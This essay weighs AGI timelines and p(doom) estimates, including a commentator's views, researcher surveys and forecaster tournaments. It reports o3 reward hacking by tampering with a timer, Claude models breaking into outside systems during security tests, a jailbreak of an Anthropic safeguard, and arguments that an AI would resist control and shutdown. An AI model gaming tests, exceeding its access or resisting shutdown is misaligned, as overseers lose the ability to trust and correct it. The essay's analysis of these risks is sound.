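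Outside forecasters give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among those who answered assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Part of the gap comes from the milestone, which is stricter than the working definition of AGI because it requires every occupation rather than nearly all, and sets the bar at the top tenth of professionals. But the assumption makes the medians earlier, because it excludes any chance that the milestone is reached after 2100.

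The best reason to give lab leaders' dates extra weight is that they can see models the public can't, but this advantage seems to be small. According to Metavert, METR judged that in early 2026 the companies' internal models had 80% horizons of three to four hours, while the best public ones had about an hour and a half. At the current rate, that is a lead of four to six months. Leaders may also know about promising experiments that no benchmark would show, but it's hard to see how a lead of months could justify dates twenty years earlier. Most of the disagreement must be about how to interpret evidence that both sides have.

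Lab leaders also have a commercial interest in sounding close to AGI, because it helps them raise money and recruit staff. This explains their calls for a slowdown less well, although David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would protect the companies already in the lead. The commercial interest is a reason to discount what lab leaders say, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, and people with no company to promote have also underestimated AI. Researchers measured how hard a problem models can solve without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, they gave a median forecast that this time horizon might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Within months of that forecast, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put it at probably 15 to 40 minutes.

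Expert opinion has also shifted back and forth. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on the world's most pressing problems, recorded a video about why many experts' timelines had grown longer, but opinion had reversed by the time it came out. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. Wiblin finds the newer evidence impressive but less decisive than it first looks, partly because models still struggle with complex real-world tasks.

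The evidence from time horizons makes the leaders' dates look more plausible than the panel's for computer work where mistakes are easy to catch. For the panel's own milestone, the late 2020s look too early. Reliability alone could add two to four years, and the occupations in which AI is weakest would add more. But the trend would have to slow a great deal for that milestone to take until 2047, and it had not visibly slowed by the time METR's tasks became too short to measure it.

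None of Dr Waku's opening posts deals with these leaders' dates. The closest is a post of 18 March 2025 about Anthropic's claim that 3,000 hours of attempts had failed to jailbreak a new safeguard for its Claude models. Dr Waku wrote that Anthropic then opened a public contest and someone found a universal jailbreak within three weeks. Dr Waku could check that claim against what happened in the following weeks, but a claim about AGI in 2028 can't be tested that way until the date is close.

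## How AI could cause catastrophe, and how likely Dr Waku thinks it is

It is unclear what p(doom) Dr Waku would give, or whether it has changed since 2023. Their opening posts and interview listings contain no number, no verbal estimate such as "unlikely", and no comment on surveys of other people's estimates.

Dr Waku's other statements narrow the range only a little. Someone who spends years making videos about AI safety presumably thinks the risk is more than negligible, but either a 2% or a 60% chance of losing humanity's future could justify that effort. In November 2024 they shared a paper that they described as an analysis of "why it makes sense to concentrate on restricting compute". Chips are easier to control than talent, because few companies make the most advanced ones and a large data centre is hard to hide. Someone who recommends this approach probably thinks that policy can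 reduce the risk, and therefore that catastrophe isn't certain.

### Where malicious goals come from

In a post on 15 March 2025, Dr Waku divided AI safety problems into three kinds according to where malicious goals come from. In robustness problems, nobody has malicious goals and the system fails. The malicious goals come from a person in misuse and from the AI in existential risk.

This division is useful because the remedies differ. Better testing helps with an unreliable system and limits on access help against criminals, but neither does much about an AI that behaves well in tests and pursues other goals afterwards. The label "existential risk" is inconsistent with the other two, though, because it describes how bad an outcome is, while they describe its cause. Any of the three sources could lead to an ordinary harm or an existential one.

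| Source of malicious goals | Ordinary harm | Possible existential harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A self-driving car misreads a road sign | A warning system reports a missile attack that isn't happening, and a nuclear war follows |
| A person | A fraudster clones someone's voice | A group designs a pandemic that kills nearly everyone |
| The AI | An agent fakes a test result | AI systems take control from people and keep it |

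A similar false alarm happened in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that the warning was false.

Others use the term more broadly than Dr Waku does. Oregon State University's *Exploration 5.2*, a course page on AI safety, lists both misalignment (an AI having goals its developers did not intend) and malicious use as causes of existential risk. Axios also describes people weaponising AI and people losing control of it as two broad paths to catastrophe. The definition affects p(doom). Someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 6% and the chance of a catastrophe from misuse at another 3% has a p(doom) of 9% by the usual definition, but 6% if they count only catastrophes caused by the AI's own goals.

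### Conflict without malice

The word "malicious" is a separate problem, because the usual argument for existential risk only needs an AI whose goals conflict with ours. Companies shape a model's goals indirectly, by rewarding behaviour that scores well in training, which strengthens whatever drives produce that behaviour. Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)*, a podcast with the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes such systems as "grown not crafted". Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), another interview with Soares, refers to the "alien drives" that may emerge.

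Almost any goal is easier to achieve if you have more resources and nobody can switch you off. Even an AI with a harmless-sounding goal could therefore have a reason to resist control, and if it were far more capable than people, it would probably succeed. It could harm people without hating them, just as loggers who clear a forest usually have nothing against the orangutans living there.

A skeptic can object that training may produce drives close enough to the intended ones, that an AI may not pursue any goal so relentlessly, or that developers may notice the problem while they can still fix it. Noticing it in time is difficult, though, because developers can only run tests in which a failure would be survivable. If a model never tries to seize power when it has no chance of succeeding, that is weak evidence about what it would do with a real chance. *Video and transcript of talk on giving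 AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) treats this difficulty as part of the highest-stakes version of the alignment problem.

Dr Waku may have meant all this by "malicious". Mindblowers introduces them as an authority on cybersecurity, and people in that field call software malicious if it does harm, without implying that it has any ill will. If Dr Waku uses the word that way, Dr Waku's last category is close to what others call misalignment. A newcomer could still easily think that an AI has to turn evil before it becomes dangerous.

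### The evidence Dr Waku points to

Dr Waku's best evidence about the goals of AI systems is METR's finding that OpenAI's o3 had attempted reward hacking, which Dr Waku posted about on 17 April 2025. (Dr Waku called the new models "o4 and o3-mini", but they were o3 and o4-mini.) METR gave more detail that June in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. On a set of AI research tasks, o3 cheated in about 30% of its runs. On a broader set of software tasks it cheated in under 1%, perhaps because it could see the scoring code less often. One task was to write a faster program. Instead, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring code had already worked out, returned it, and tampered with the timing. When METR asked o3 whether this was what the user intended, it answered no ten times out of ten.

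This is quite good evidence for one step of the argument, that training that rewards a measured result can produce a model that optimizes the measurement, even when it can identify that the user wanted something else. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed that the problem persisted after o3. But cheating on a timer is very different from seeking power over people, and the o3 results don't show any goal beyond the task.

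According to Axios, AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown before it could cause a catastrophe by itself. Models are already getting into real-world systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. They had been told they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that they weren't. Anthropic judged the models reckless and found no attempt at concealment. These cases fit the idea of conflict without malice much better than they fit Dr Waku's wording.

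Dr Waku thinks developers cannot fully secure language models against misuse. The attackers discussed in their ControlAI interview use current models, so this danger does not depend on AGI. Causing an existential catastrophe would be harder, because attackers would also need materials, practical skill and a weapon that leaves too few survivors for humanity to recover. ControlAI writes in its listing for another episode, *Avoiding Extinction with Andrea Miotti and Connor Leahy*, that the risk of extinction "grows alarmingly quickly". This is ControlAI's position, and guests on its podcast do not necessarily share it.

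Dr Waku's May 2025 post announcing Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is not an endorsement either. An 80,000 Hours page with the same title, about a video on the book, summarises the book's claim as "the current trajectory to superintelligent AI will kill everyone". Soares wants an international ban on research towards superintelligence.

Someone who fully accepted the claim in the book's title could still have a p(doom) well short of 100%, because the claim is conditional on someone building superintelligence. If they thought a ban had a 70% chance of holding, their p(doom) from superintelligence would be about 30%.

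### What researchers and public figures say

The best-known survey dates from autumn 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (January 2024) reports the results. Random groups of respondents answered different versions of the question.

| What the researchers gave a probability for | Mean | Median |
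|---|---|---|
| AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same outcome within 100 years | 14.4% | 5% |
| The same outcome because people are unable to control advanced AI | 19.4% | 10% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% but the mean is 14%. Quoting a mean from this survey instead of the median can make researchers sound three times as worried.

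The median answer to the question about control was twice as high as the median for extinction or disempowerment from any AI cause, even though losing control is only one of those causes and so can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. If a few extra words can double the median, the survey is not precise enough to distinguish 5% from 10%. It does show that a large share of AI researchers did not regard the risk as negligible, although only about 15% of those invited took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply.

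Professional forecasters have given much lower numbers. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups debated for months, but their estimates hardly converged. The superforecasters' general record is a good reason to take them seriously, but they have underestimated how fast AI would progress. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%, but AI reached it in July 2025.

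Severin Field's newer survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different goals all give an AI reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. Understanding the argument may make people worried, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about it.

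Few people outside the field had heard of these numbers until September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of extinction. Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon offered no emails, screenshots or specific examples of leaders ignoring danger signs. The complaint is fair when judging whether AI companies have behaved badly, but it matters less when judging whether AI is dangerous, because METR's findings are public.

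Axios collected some of the estimates circulating that month. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%. Elon Musk has said around 20%, Dario Amodei 10% to 25%, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, gives no number but thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Most of these estimates come without a date, and they don't all describe the same event. Amodei's is for a catastrophic outcome, which doesn't have to mean extinction.

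Probability estimates depend on which event is being estimated. In an interview with Shapira, the streamer Destiny put the chance of human extinction within 100 years at under 1%, and the chance of at least nine-tenths of humanity dying at probably under 5%. Both figures cover every cause, not just AI.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". LeCun says much the same, even though he and Hinton disagree about the danger itself.

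Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a fuller version of this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, but AI has never caused human extinction. The second is to calculate it from a theory, as astronomers use the laws of physics to calculate the chance of an asteroid impact, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, which they think is too unreliable here for governments to act on.

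Checking people's judgement against results, as we normally would, works badly for rare disasters. Suppose one person gives a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2040 and another gives 10%. If no catastrophe happens by then, the evidence favours the first person by only 1.1 to 1 (0.99 ÷ 0.90). If one does happen, there may be no survivors to compare the forecasts.

People usually reply that decisions need some estimate. If a government does nothing because nobody can measure AI risk, it is acting as if the risk were small. It has no better evidence for that than Hinton has for his estimate of 10% to 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that governments should prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

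They are right about many policies, but not all. Amodei's proposed delay of 60 to 90 days could be worthwhile even if the risk is 1%. An indefinite ban on superintelligence would give up enormous benefits, so the case for it depends much more on whether the risk is nearer 1% or 50%. Nobody can defend an estimate of 10% over one of 12%, but the difference between 0.1% and 50% still matters.

### How a change in timelines changes p(doom)

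A person's p(doom) can rise even if they have learned nothing new about how dangerous AI is. For catastrophes that require AGI,

P(catastrophe by 2040) = P(AGI by 2040) × P(catastrophe by 2040, if AGI arrives by then).

For example, a hypothetical person might think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe by then if it does arrive. Their p(doom) would be 10%. If several impressive models came out and the person raised the chance of AGI by 2040 to 80%, their p(doom) would rise to 16%, even though they thought AGI was no more dangerous than before.

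In practice both terms may change. Someone might think that an earlier AGI would leave less time for safety research, and raise the 20% to 25%. Their p(doom) would then be 20%, with six points of the ten-point rise coming from the dates alone. If misuse of weaker AI carries a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2040 without AGI, the original 10% becomes 10.5%.

Timelines affect p(doom) much less over a long period. Someone who already gives AGI a 95% chance of arriving by 2100 can raise that only slightly. If they raise it to 98% and keep the same 20% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives, their p(doom) for the century goes from 19% to 19.6%. So if Dr Waku gave a higher p(doom) than before, it would be important to know what period it covered and whether Dr Waku's expected date for AGI had also changed.

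Justin Helps's estimates show how much the timeline can affect p(doom). In the interview with Shapira, Helps put p(doom) at 5% by 2040 and 70% by 2100. If Helps's 95% estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone once it is able to applies to both dates, these figures imply about a 5% chance that AI will be able to do so by 2040 (0.05 ÷ 0.95) and a 74% chance by 2100 (0.70 ÷ 0.95). The difference between the two p(doom) figures would then come entirely from the timeline.
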